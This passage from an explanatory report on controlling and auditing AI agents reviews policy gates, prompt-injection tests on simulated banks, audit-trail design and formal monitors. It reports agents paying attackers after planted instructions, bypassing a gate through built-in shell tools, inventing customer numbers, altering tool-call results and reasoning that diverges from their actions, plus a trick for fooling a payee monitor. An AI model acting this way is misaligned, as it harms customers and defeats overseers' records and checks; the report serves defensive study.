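POLICYGUIDE, Kang and colleagues' own system, tries to keep the agent on course before it proposes a bad call. A language model first turns the policy into a graph of required steps. Each time the customer writes, a second model reads the conversation, finds the first step that the agent hasn't completed and tells the agent what to do about it. Kang and colleagues compared this with PolicyGuard, an earlier system of theirs in which a model checks each proposed change to the database. The table gives the share of tasks that the GPT 5.4 agent would pass four times in a row:

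| | No check | Check on each change | Guide for the whole procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retailer | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telephone company | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The differences at the retailer are too small to be significant. At the telephone company, the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to change on their phone and confirm that the fix worked. Many of these steps don't change the company's database, so checking the database for changes can't show whether the agent skipped them.

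Skipped steps often don't lower the score either. Two of the researchers independently listed the steps required for a sample of telephone tasks, agreed on a final version and applied it to 160 conversations for each system. Only 35.4% of the conversations that the unguided agent passed contained every required step in the right order. The share of all conversations that both passed and followed the procedure was 17.5% without a check, 13.1% with the check on changes and 56.2% with the guide. The equivalent in a clinic would be an agent that processes a renewal correctly but never confirms the patient's identity.

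An agent can ignore the guide's advice, though. The software intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately repeats the call will get through. The guide costs about 40 cents per conversation. A bank could use it to help the agent do its job, but would still need a gate to stop payments.

On the airline tasks, the guide also raised the scores of agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 72% to 78%, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 48% to 68%, again measured over four attempts in a row. For Claude, the simpler check on changes did equally well. In a separate test with 20 airline tasks, simulated customers lied to get changes they weren't entitled to. They succeeded in 20.0% of attempts against the GPT 5.4 agent without the guide or the check, 12.5% against the agent with the check on changes and 8.7% against the agent with the guide.

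### What a second model costs on long tasks

A model that judges every step has to read a growing conversation, and each rejection makes it longer. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They ran 2,970 conversations with three designs: an agent alone, an agent with a planner and a general checker, and the same arrangement with the policy's safety rules added to the checker's instructions. In each run, one model played every role. After three rejections in one turn, the software let the last proposal through.

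The two designs with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and suppliers charge for) but added little safety. GPT-OSS-20B passed 22.7% of airline attempts alone and 23.3% with the checker that had the safety rules, but every successful attempt in both cases contained a violation. In the best combination, 5.3% of attempts passed without a violation. In a separate retail test, doubling the limit from 15 turns to 30 raised success only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and limits of up to 80 turns brought no further gain.

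Sah and colleagues also report that the checker intercepted 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's improper proposals at the retailer. They say the results were still poor because the agents failed to recover after a rejection. Recovery was rare, which explains why tasks failed but not why almost every successful retail conversation contained a violation. The improper calls in those conversations must have got past the checker, so the 94% presumably covers only violations that the checker could recognise.

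Most of this model's violations at the retailer involved inventing a customer or order number. In one conversation, the customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop happened to accept this, the agent changed the order, and the benchmark recorded a success. A model reading the conversation may not identify where a number came from, but software can check whether it appears in an earlier tool result or customer message. Sah and colleagues propose a gate based on this check but did not test it.

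Yu and colleagues' result is stronger evidence about small models checking themselves than about second models in general. When they rebuilt PolicyGuard for the airline, it did about as well as their gate on task success. But when the checker was a model running on their own machines, the agent passed only 16.0% of tasks five times in a row, compared with 32.0% with the gate. The gate barely slowed conversations, which averaged 21.3 seconds with it and 20.1 seconds without it.

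### Attacks on a simulated bank

On AgentDojo's banking suite, Yu and colleagues ran each of the 144 pairs twice, again with Gemma 4 26B, and compared their gate with other defences:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Mark outside text as untrusted | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
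| Repeat the user's request to the agent | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Remove tools the task doesn't seem to need | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, with rules a model writes for each task | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| Gate | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The gated agent still proposed a call with the attacker's account number or password in 122 of the 288 runs, but the gate blocked every such call. Yu and colleagues also wrote a tougher version of the attack, with false claims that the customer had approved the payment and that the payee was already known. It succeeded in 34.7% of 144 runs without the gate and in none with it, because text in a document can't supply the facts the gate uses.

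Without an attack, the gate lowered task completion from 79.2% to 70.8%, but this is based on only 48 runs, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. The gate refused three payments in those runs. Two were legitimate payments of the bill whose account number appeared only in the bill file, and the third was a refund that the agent was about to send to the wrong account. The remaining difference came from runs in which the gate refused nothing, so chance probably accounts for some of it.

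Task completion fell much more elsewhere. On the Slack suite, similar rules cut successful attacks from 70.5% to zero but also cut completed tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Completed tasks fell from 87.5% to 65.0% in the office suite and from 75.0% to 70.0% in a travel suite. The difference depends on whether the user names the target of an action or the agent finds it by reading. Users of the simulated bank mostly pay people they name or have paid before. A Slack user may ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague has posted, and the gate can't distinguish that colleague's link from an attacker's.

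### The payment that every rule allowed

The zero in the banking table means that no money reached the attacker, but customers could still lose money. One planted instruction told the agent to make a payment that included the account number of a friend of the customer. In 8 of the 288 gated runs, the agent made a payment the customer hadn't requested to somebody the customer already knew, nearly always that friend.

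The payment went through these checks:

1. The rule about known payees allowed it, because the friend's account was in the transaction history.
2. Another rule blocked changes that the customer hadn't asked for. To apply it, the gate treated any payment to a known payee as requested, so this rule allowed the payment too.
3. The third rule concerned passwords and didn't apply.
4. AgentDojo's scorer found that the attacker's goal hadn't come about, and recorded a failed attack.

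This action is permitted but harmful. The payments totaled only 710 dollars over the eight runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, it happened in 11 of 140 runs and cost 41,250 dollars. The agent sent 40,000 dollars of that in four equal payments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. A limit of 5,000 dollars per payment would have stopped those four payments but none of the payments to the friend in the Gemma runs.

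Yu and colleagues say the policy permits these payments, and its sentence about known payees does. But the policy also forbids any change the customer didn't ask for in their own messages, and a compliance officer would probably say that this sentence forbade paying the friend. On that reading, the encoded rule was weaker than the policy, and the harm came partly from translating the policy into the rule.

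Yu and colleagues suggest a rule that links each payment to a request for that particular payment, but they haven't tested one. Ameur and colleagues' system attempts something similar by checking whether the user authorised this recipient for this task. Even a perfect rule of this type would let the agent pay the printer for undelivered brochures if the customer had asked it to pay that bill.

### Training a model to look for violations

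Fixed tests contain only situations that somebody thought of. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter auditor model to search for others by talking to an agent as a customer would. The agent uses a 30-billion-parameter model and works for a simulated flight-booking service with 8 tools and 20 policies. The auditor sees only the conversation, but during training, software checks the agent's hidden tool calls and rewards the auditor for policy violations. The reward is higher for serious violations and for messages that a real customer might write. A second violation of the same policy in one conversation earns half the credit and later ones earn nothing, which encourages the auditor to look for new kinds of failure.

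Over 50 test conversations, the best trained auditors got the agent to break 12 of the 20 policies at least once. An untrained 30-billion-parameter model got it to break 7, and random customer requests led it to break 1.

Some of the scoring in that comparison relied on a language model, which judged poorly. On 208 examples of the four policies it had scored, two human annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the scoring model matched their verdict on only 39.6%. One auditor had learned to exploit these errors. During its training, the number of supposed failures to obtain confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed software check confirmed none of them. When Mishra and colleagues rescored everything with fixed checks, the best auditors had still found violations of 11 policies, compared with 7 for the untrained model and 1 for a script of prepared conversations.

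A 30-billion-parameter model that simply played a cooperative customer found violations of 12 policies under the fixed checks, one more than the trained auditors, because it completed bookings and so reached the rules that apply only then. In the trained auditors' conversations, over 90% of the agent's tool calls were searches, which left several of the most serious policies untested. The method transferred only partly to τ-bench, where training raised the number of violations in 50 conversations from 13 to 29 but the number of different policies broken only from 2 to 3 out of 10.

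These counts show which policies an agent can break, but they give little evidence of how often ordinary customers would lead it to break them. The tested agent also had no gate. A bank could run the same kind of search against a gated agent on a copy of its systems. Any violation that still got through would suggest a missing rule or a path around the gate.

### From simulated airlines to banks and clinics

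None of these experiments tested an agent under the working policy of a real bank, insurer or clinic. AgentDojo's simulated bank has 16 tasks, and the gate's developers wrote the policy for it. VeriGuard's test with intensive-care data covered who may read which records, but not changes to treatment. Mishra and colleagues name healthcare and finance as areas for future work.

Suitable benchmarks are hard to find even without that restriction. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second one on which to test their gates and found none with all the properties they needed:

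- The agent acts through tool calls that software can read.
- The tools carry out forbidden actions without raising an error.
- Software can decide from the data whether an action is forbidden.
- The scoring examines the final state of the system.
- The tasks lead agents to break the policy.

In the closest candidate, a simulated office called WorkBench, users rarely push the agent towards a violation. A clinic that builds its own test would need both patients who plead for an early renewal and patients who qualify for one.

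A bank can expect a gate to greatly reduce violations of the rules it encodes, since that result held for two different models and for policies the gate's developers hadn't written. How many violations would remain is much less certain. The airline test had 3 violations in 116 calls, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 7.3%. At those rates, a bank's agent that made 10,000 payments a month would make 90 to 730 improper ones. Zero successful attacks in 288 runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% if the runs were independent. They repeated the same 16 tasks and 9 goals, however, so the uncertainty is greater.

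How much legitimate work a gate blocks depends on the job, so figures from an airline or a Slack workspace are a poor guide to other jobs. Yu and colleagues' explanation suggests a rough estimate that a firm could make beforehand, although they haven't tested it on new domains. The bank could count last month's invoices whose payee the customer had neither named nor paid before. The clinic could count the renewals in which the right dose appeared only in a hospital letter.

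## Producing an audit trail of agent actions

An auditor needs an audit trail to establish what an agent did with a real customer's money, because tests in a simulated bank can't show that. An audit trail is a set of stored records from which a third party can reconstruct what the agent did and who authorised it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) points out that a typical log captures only an event such as "payment executed", with no link to what the user asked for, who approved it or which agents passed the task along.

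### What a record has to contain

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype logging system that divides the record of each action into eight parts: the call the model proposed, the rules used to check it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the material the agent had read, the software versions, and the chain of agents that delegated the task. A bank would also record the customer's words and the prompt version. FINRA suggests that brokers keep logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version was in use and when, according to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise.

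Here is a complete record of the invoice agent's genuine payment to the printer, with invented values:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and run | Record 4 of run R-5521 |
| Time | 2 April 2026, 10:14:07 UTC |
| On behalf of | Customer C-1180 |
| Request | "Settle the March bill from the printer", message M-1, 10:13:41 |
| Agent | invoice-agent-03, using its own login |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version; prompt version 14 |
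| Material read | Invoice file F-310, with its hash; payment history, lookup T-2 |
| Proposed call | `pay(account="7731", amount=4800)` |
| Rule version | Payment rules, version 9 |
| Facts the gate used | `history("7731")`, from lookup T-2 |
| Gate decision | Allow; known-payee rule and 5,000-dollar limit both satisfied |
| Approval | Not required below 5,000 dollars |
| Override | None |
| Executed call | `pay(account="7731", amount=4800)` |
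| Result | Accepted; ledger entry L-88213 |
| Previous record's hash | 9c41… (64 characters) |

The record includes both the proposed call and the executed call because they can differ. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a mismatch between the approved and executed actions among the problems that evidence about agents should expose. The record includes the rule version so that an auditor in December doesn't judge an April payment by December's rules. For the approval, "not required" is better than a blank, which could also mean that somebody forgot to record it. If an employee had overridden the gate, the record would need that person's identity, the reason and the gate's original decision.

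The gate decides before there is a result, so no piece of software has all of this information at once. In practice, a system writes several entries that share a run number. It should store the gate's decision before it sends the payment, so that a crash partway through leaves a decision with no result, which an auditor can notice, rather than a payment with no record.

Separate fields also make records easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the rule check connected with it. A text search returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. They created both the failure and the queries, so the difference might be smaller in a real investigation.

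*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for audit trails. The March version of the format has eleven mandatory fields, but they omit information an auditor needs. The model's name is optional, and for a tool call the format requires a hash of the arguments (a short fingerprint computed from the data) but not the arguments themselves. An auditor could use the hash to confirm that a separately stored copy of the arguments hadn't changed, but without that copy couldn't tell whether the agent had paid $48 or $4,800.

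### Where to capture it

A firm can record an action in the agent framework (the software that runs the model and passes on its calls), at the gate, on the tool server that carries out the call, or in the system of record, such as the payments ledger. Each has a different part of the story:

| Place | What it can record | What it misses | Omissions it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Request, prompt, material read, chat messages, proposed calls | What programs started by the agent do; whether the ledger changed | Proposed calls that never reached the gate |
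| Gate | Rule version, facts, decisions, refusals | Anything that goes around it | Refusals missing from the framework's log |
| Tool server | The call as it arrived, and the result | The customer's request; calls the gate refused | Calls that arrived with no gate decision |
| System of record | The final change and the login that made it | Refused calls; reasons | Changes made by any route, including a stored password |

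The gate's own log is a natural starting point for an audit trail, but it is not enough because it misses actions that bypass the gate. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gate that runs on a separate machine from the agent. In tests with two agent products, Kodathala left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gate, so the gate had nothing to log.

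Kühlewind and Birkholz want each party to record its own part, with services recording the request as it arrived at their boundary, not as the agent reported it. The auditor can then compare the service's record with the agent's. They acknowledge that this approach fails if a service refuses to keep records or if the operators of all the components collude.

The ledger is the best source for finding unlogged payments, but some harms leave no entry there. For example, only the framework records bad dosage advice given in a chat.

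### Detecting changes to the records

Whoever runs the logging system can usually edit the logs, and that may be the person with something to hide. A hash chain makes edits visible. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, so that

hₙ = H(recordₙ), where recordₙ contains hₙ₋₁

H is the hash function and n is the record's position. Real systems mostly use SHA-256, which turns any data into 64 characters. For a version that a reader can check by hand, add the account number, the amount and the previous hash, divide by 997 and keep the remainder:

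| Record | Payment | Previous hash, stored in the record | This record's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 dollars to 3302 | 0 | 561 |
| 2 | 4,800 dollars to 9046 | 561 | 449 |
| 3 | 1,200 dollars to 5518 | 449 | 188 |

For record 2, the sum is 9046 + 4800 + 561 = 14,407, which leaves a remainder of 449 when divided by 997. Record 3 therefore stores 449.

Now suppose record 2 is the payment to the attacker. An employee overrode the gate to let it through, then changed the account in the log to 7731 to make it look like an ordinary payment to the printer. When an auditor recomputes the hash, the sum is 13,092 and the remainder is 131, but record 3 still contains 449. The auditor therefore knows that somebody has altered record 2 or the hash stored in record 3.

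(The toy function is easy to fool, because raising the amount by one and lowering the account number by one gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.)

The employee can still hide his change. The calculation involves no secret, so he can replace 449 with 131 in record 3, and the whole chain will be valid again. This changes record 3's hash from 188 to 867, but no fourth record stores the old value, so nobody would notice unless they had kept a copy of 188 somewhere he couldn't reach. Such a copy, called an anchor, also protects against the simpler trick of deleting record 3, which would otherwise go unnoticed because records 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves.

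Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic log of 10,000 events, tampering at ten positions. The chain alone caught edits and deletions at every position except the last event. They then had the software hash each batch of 100 records in pairs, then hash pairs of those hashes, and so on until one value, the root, remained. With these batch hashes added, the system caught tampering at all ten positions. Only publishing the roots exposed a fork, in which the operator shows two valid versions of the log to different people. These detection rates depend on having the right evidence to compare. After a break-in, detecting that the end of the log was cut off still requires a copy on another machine.

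Even a well-anchored chain can't reveal payments that nobody logged, such as money the invoice agent sends using the stored password. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals, and propose as future work that special hardware could certify that the unmodified recording software was running. A chain also preserves false entries. If the logging software writes "customer approved" because the agent claimed so, the chain proves only that the entry hasn't changed since.

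### Signatures, storage and distance from the agent

A digital signature also indicates who wrote a record. The writer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who alters a record can recompute a plain hash, but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. In Sharif's format, the agent signs its own records. This is weak protection if the key is stored on the agent's machine, because someone who takes over the machine can sign false entries. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that a separate auditing service sign the records with its own key. They argue that an agent that records itself can produce useful monitoring data, but not proof that a third party would accept.

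Kodathala keeps the log, the rules and the keys on the gate's machine, for which the agent has no credentials. This protects them from a hijacked agent, but not from a hijacked gate or a dishonest administrator. Someone with full access to his audit database could rewrite all of it, and only an outside anchor would expose the change. Write-once storage, one of the two forms that the SEC allows for brokers' records, makes such rewriting much harder. It doesn't help with records that were false when they arrived, so nobody should trust entries made after an intruder takes over the recording machine.

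Where to anchor the log depends on who might later dispute it. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events costs $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. If one event occurs each second, anchoring in batches of 100 leaves roughly the latest 100 seconds of events unprotected. They consider hash chains with write-once storage enough for internal audit, and a blockchain worthwhile when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a trusted intermediary. A bank could get much of the benefit by sending each day's final hash to its outside auditor.

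### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text may not be the real reason for the action. Suppose the invoice agent pays account 9046 and writes, "The customer confirmed the new bank details." This is evidence only that the agent wrote the sentence. An auditor would need to check the customer's messages to see whether the customer confirmed the details.

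Researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. They often slip a hint into a question, establish that the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models mentioned the hints in less than 20% of the cases where they had used them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that results also vary with where and how a cue reaches the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found, in openly available models, that the reasoning and the final answer can also diverge.

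For agents, the mismatch can occur at different points. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) compared stated behaviour with tool-call logs and found that AI systems promise to follow instructions about process and then don't. *Mind the GAP* found that safe behaviour in text doesn't carry over to tool calls. It also looked for runs in which a model wrote about a risk and then made the forbidden call anyway. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents carried out the decisions they stated, but those decisions didn't follow from their stated reasoning. The measured rate of inconsistency in that study varied tenfold with the method of extracting the stated decision from the text, which is a reason for caution about the numbers in this field.

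METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in August 2025, however, that written reasoning can be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" in the sense of these experiments. A model may not need to write down a simple hint, but it does need to write out the steps of a hard problem. An investigator who wants to know how the agent confused two invoices might well find the answer in its reasoning.

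Designers of audit trails disagree about whether to record the agent's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy problems, and suppliers' contracts may forbid logging it. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow for recording it where the model exposes it, and the FSB's draft suggested that firms may record it. A reasonable compromise is to keep it, where the contract permits, in a field labelled as the agent's statement, and never to use it to fill the fields for approvals or facts. The same caution applies to the optional risk and confidence scores in Sharif's format if the agent supplies them.

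### Patient data, deletion and volume

A complete audit trail also contains sensitive information. The clinic's log would record that patient P-204 asked for oxycodone and the reasons he gave. According to the National Law Review, the OCC's framework lists sensitive information in prompts and logs as a risk, so a bank has to protect the same records that an examiner may want to see.

One answer is to keep the messages and arguments in an encrypted store and put their hashes in the chain. Hashing alone doesn't always hide the content. The clinic's agent is allowed to renew only three drugs, so anybody with a list of patient numbers could hash every combination of patient and drug and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the data before hashing prevents this, provided the value stays secret.

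Encryption also lets a firm show an auditor only part of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so someone investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. If a court orders the firm to hand over the key for a whole batch, whoever receives it can read every event in that batch.

Deleting a record breaks the chain, so Kodathala's system clears the encrypted content but keeps the row. An auditor can confirm that a record existed but can't find out what the agent did. A clinic therefore has to determine how long it is legally required to keep the content before it promises to erase any patient's data. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that whether destroying a key counts as erasure under European privacy law depends on the circumstances.

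Storage is the smaller problem. The full system used 512 bytes per event, or about 51 megabytes for 100,000 events, compared with 272 bytes per event for a plain log. The typical delay was about 0.048 milliseconds per event, which no customer would notice. These figures come mostly from synthetic events, and a bank that also keeps every conversation and invoice will need far more space.

### When one agent hands over to another

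Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Even if each company has an accurate log of its own part, she still can't tell which agent made the mistake or who owes her a refund.

They propose that every request carry a number for the whole job, a reference to the previous step, and the identities of the acting agent and the person it acts for. They also define a delegation record, which states who gave authority to whom, for what and until when, and a separate record of permission changes. If a customer approves a higher payment limit at 10:02, an auditor can use the record of that change to see that a payment above the old limit at 10:01 lacked authority.

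A name in a log doesn't prove who made a request, so Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that a delegation between organisations carry a signed token stating its scope. A payment company could then use the token to show that the bank's agent asked for 4,800 dollars and had the authority to do so. The audit trail still has gaps if agents communicate through an unrecorded channel, which *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* lists as an evidence failure.

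Tracing a job across companies also exposes the customer, because every service along the way could learn who took part earlier and roughly how large the job was. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain of names with a meaningless code at the company's boundary. The company that keeps the key must then be willing to produce it in a dispute.

Payment firms have been working on the narrower problem of proving that a customer authorised an agent's purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed "mandates". An intent mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent may make later, while the customer is away. A cart mandate covers particular goods at a particular price, and a payment mandate shows the card network or bank that an agent was involved. For the invoice agent, a signed instruction to pay 4,800 dollars to account 7731 would be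 much better evidence than a line in a chat. But a signed instruction to "settle the March bill from the printer" would still not specify the account number.

### Logging standards are still drafts

A bank can choose from several recognised formats, none of them settled. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for the data that software emits for monitoring. Its official pages, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, mark the rules for agents and model calls as "Development". In June 2026 the project moved these rules to their own repository, which had no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*.

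OpenTelemetry's field names have kept changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in five successive versions, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's supplier and a new structure for chat history. OpenTelemetry also tells makers of existing logging software not to switch versions by default, so two of a bank's systems may use different names for the same thing. Each log should include the version it follows. Shared field names also don't prevent an operator from editing the data.

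Formal standards bodies are further along with AI logging in general. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by early June 2026. The European standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), was also still a draft. It went out for comment on 28 May and is meant to support the logging duty in the EU's AI Act. According to VDE, a German standards organisation, its scope includes how to choose the events to log, how to support monitoring after sale, and what to put in the instructions for use.

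Work specifically on agents has less backing. Sharif's format, revised in August 2026, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture are both individual drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it expires after six months. A supplier that advertises compliance with an "IETF audit standard" for agents is therefore probably referring to an individual draft. In July the IETF declined Kühlewind's (2026) request for a session on agent auditing, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Work on agent identity has progressed further at the IETF. A working group adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft on how agents prove who they are and what they may do, and has since replaced it with a newer document.

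## Checking the audit trail

An audit trail shows nothing about an agent until somebody checks it. Suppose the bank's invoice agent now makes 10,000 payments a day, and an auditor has the records for April. Nobody can read 300,000 traces, so she works in this order:

1. Compare the log with the payments ledger to find out whether the log is complete.
2. Run the policy rules again over every stored trace.
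3. Have reviewers judge a random sample for problems that rules can't detect.
4. Trace each exception to its cause.
5. Report the result with an error bound.

The comparison with the ledger comes first because the log can't reveal its own gaps.

### Reconciling the log with the ledger

In accounting, reconciliation means matching two separately kept records item by item and explaining every difference. Comparing totals isn't enough, because differences can cancel out. Suppose the gate's log for 2 April shows 10,000 approved payments and the ledger shows 10,000 payments made. The totals would match even if one approved payment had failed because the supplier had closed its account, and the ledger included a payment of 4,800 dollars to account 9046 that never went through the gate.

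The auditor should therefore match each ledger entry to a gate decision by its reference number, then compare the payee, the amount and the time. Each kind of mismatch suggests different causes:

| Mismatch | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Ledger payment with no gate decision | The payment went around the gate, or the gate failed to log it |
| Approved call with no ledger payment | The payment failed or is still pending, or the log entry is false |
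| Different payee or amount | Something changed the call after the check, or the two systems use different units |
| One approval, two ledger payments | The software retried after a delay and paid twice |
| Refused call, but a matching payment | The agent found another route, or an employee overrode the gate without a record |

The auditor should extract from the ledger every payment made from the accounts the agent can reach, then set aside those that a customer or employee demonstrably made. If she selects only payments made with the agent's own login, she will miss those made with the stored password. She should run the query herself, because the agent's operators could leave out rows that reflect badly on them.

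Records on the agent's side need this outside check because agents sometimes interfere with them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had altered the results of their tool calls. Those agents were taking part in a hacking evaluation, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an invoice agent would do this.

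Reconciliation covers only actions that a second system also records. To check lookups of customer files, the auditor can use the database's access log, if there is one. The two records must also be produced independently. If the bank's software fills the ledger's reference field from the gate's log, an error in the log will appear in both.

### Running the rules again

Once the log is complete, software can check all of it, so this step needs no sampling. In Hua and colleagues' system, checking a trace of 10,000 records took about 0.3 seconds.

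In the first of two passes, the auditor can rerun the gate's rules on the facts the gate stored, using the rule version that applied at the time. Every decision should match the recorded one. A mismatch means the gate has a fault, somebody altered a record, or the log gives the wrong rule version.

The second pass uses rules that somebody else has written from the policy, because the gate's own rules would repeat the gate's omissions. It can also include rules that no gate could apply. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, describe a language whose rules can both block live calls and score finished traces. One of their examples is

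G( search → F cite )

where G means "always" and F means "eventually": a citation must follow every search. A gate can't refuse a search under this rule, since the citation may still come. Only when the run has ended can software tell that it never did. The bank might have a similar rule that the agent must send the customer a receipt after each payment.

Elkoussy and Perez also combine the results into a score between 0 and 1, in which each rule has a weight chosen by its designer. The score is useful for training a model, one of their aims. But an auditor should report the violations themselves, because a run in which the agent paid a thief could still score 0.95 by satisfying all the minor rules.

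How many violations a second check can detect depends on how the firm records the agent's actions. Hua and colleagues designed a kind of insurance in which an agent's provider deposits money and pays the user if fixed rules, run over the stored trace, show that the agent broke a promise. They tested the rules on recorded runs from several benchmarks. In customer-service runs at a simulated airline and retailer, the rules detected only 16% to 19% of the runs with a violation, depending on the model. Much of the evidence, such as the customer's consent, was in ordinary chat, which fixed rules can't check. Detection rose to between 58% and 63% after the researchers gave the agent a tool that asks for permission and stores the answer as a separate record.

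Across all the benchmarks, the detection rate rose from 63.6% to 79.8%, while false alarms rose only from 6.7% to 7.4% of clean runs. But these averages overstate the method's effectiveness. They include successful attacks from AgentDojo, where the rules caught more than 90%, partly because the researchers could write rules against known attacks, such as a ban on sending one particular phishing link. A bank couldn't write a similar rule to block transfers to a thief's account, because it doesn't know the account number in advance. A run also counted as detected if the rules found any one of its violations, so they may have missed others in the same run.

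### What a formal monitor caught and missed

Kekatos and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a formal monitor on recorded agent traces. They used runtime verification, which means checking a trace against formal rules, with the rules written in metric first-order temporal logic. In this logic, a rule can refer to the order of events ("temporal"), to any payee or file without naming each one ("first-order"), and to elapsed time, as in "within the previous 24 hours" ("metric").

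A script sorted the tool calls in each recorded run into classes by words in the tools' names. For example, `delete` marked a destructive action and `send_money` a financial one. The script discarded calls that only read data. MonPoly, an existing program, then checked the remaining calls against five general rules. Each rule required an earlier approval for one class of risky action: destroying data, removing a protection, moving money, sending information out, or changing settings and operating devices.

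The recordings came from AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent and no defence, and from STAC, a collection of attacks in which every step looks harmless until the last:

| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
| Ordinary AgentDojo runs | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |

The monitor missed 136 STAC attacks because they ended in an action outside the five classes, such as a change to a spam filter or a calendar. It flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo's banking suite, but also 79.2% of the ordinary runs, because banking agents routinely move money.

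Temporal logic contributed little to these results. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so none of the 6,899 recorded runs contained an explicit approval. A rule requiring earlier approval therefore flagged every risky action, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations from τ-bench, by contrast, the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything.

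History helped when the rule concerned the payee. Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the first, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the transactions. In the second, it goes to an account that appears only in an attacker's email. A check on the last call alone can't tell them apart, but a known-payee rule like the bank's can. The researchers tested one on the banking runs, and a similar rule about email recipients on the office runs:

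| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bank: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Bank: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office: anything sent out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of ordinary banking runs, but it missed some more attacks. There were only 25 of these runs, so the drop was from 11 to 6, though the improvement held when the researchers pooled 700 ordinary runs from many models. If the rule flagged 24% of the bank's 10,000 daily payments, staff would still have 2,400 alarms to investigate each day.

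An attacker can also write to the history that the rule relies on. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line, formatted as an account record, that named the attacker as a past recipient. The monitor then cleared 94% of the 403 banking runs it had flagged. They fixed this by counting a payee as known only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. The original and repaired rules gave identical results on untampered traces, so an auditor has to plant a false line to find out which one a bank uses.

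Three other monitors, including one with a mathematically verified core, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks as MonPoly. This is good evidence that MonPoly applied the rules correctly. But all four read the same classified events, so their agreement doesn't show that the script classified the tools correctly. The script's classes exactly matched hand-made labels for 47 of 54 tools.

### Sampling what rules can't judge

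Software can't determine whether an invoice was genuine or a renewal was wise, so the auditor reviews a random sample of cases. The size of the sample limits what she can claim.

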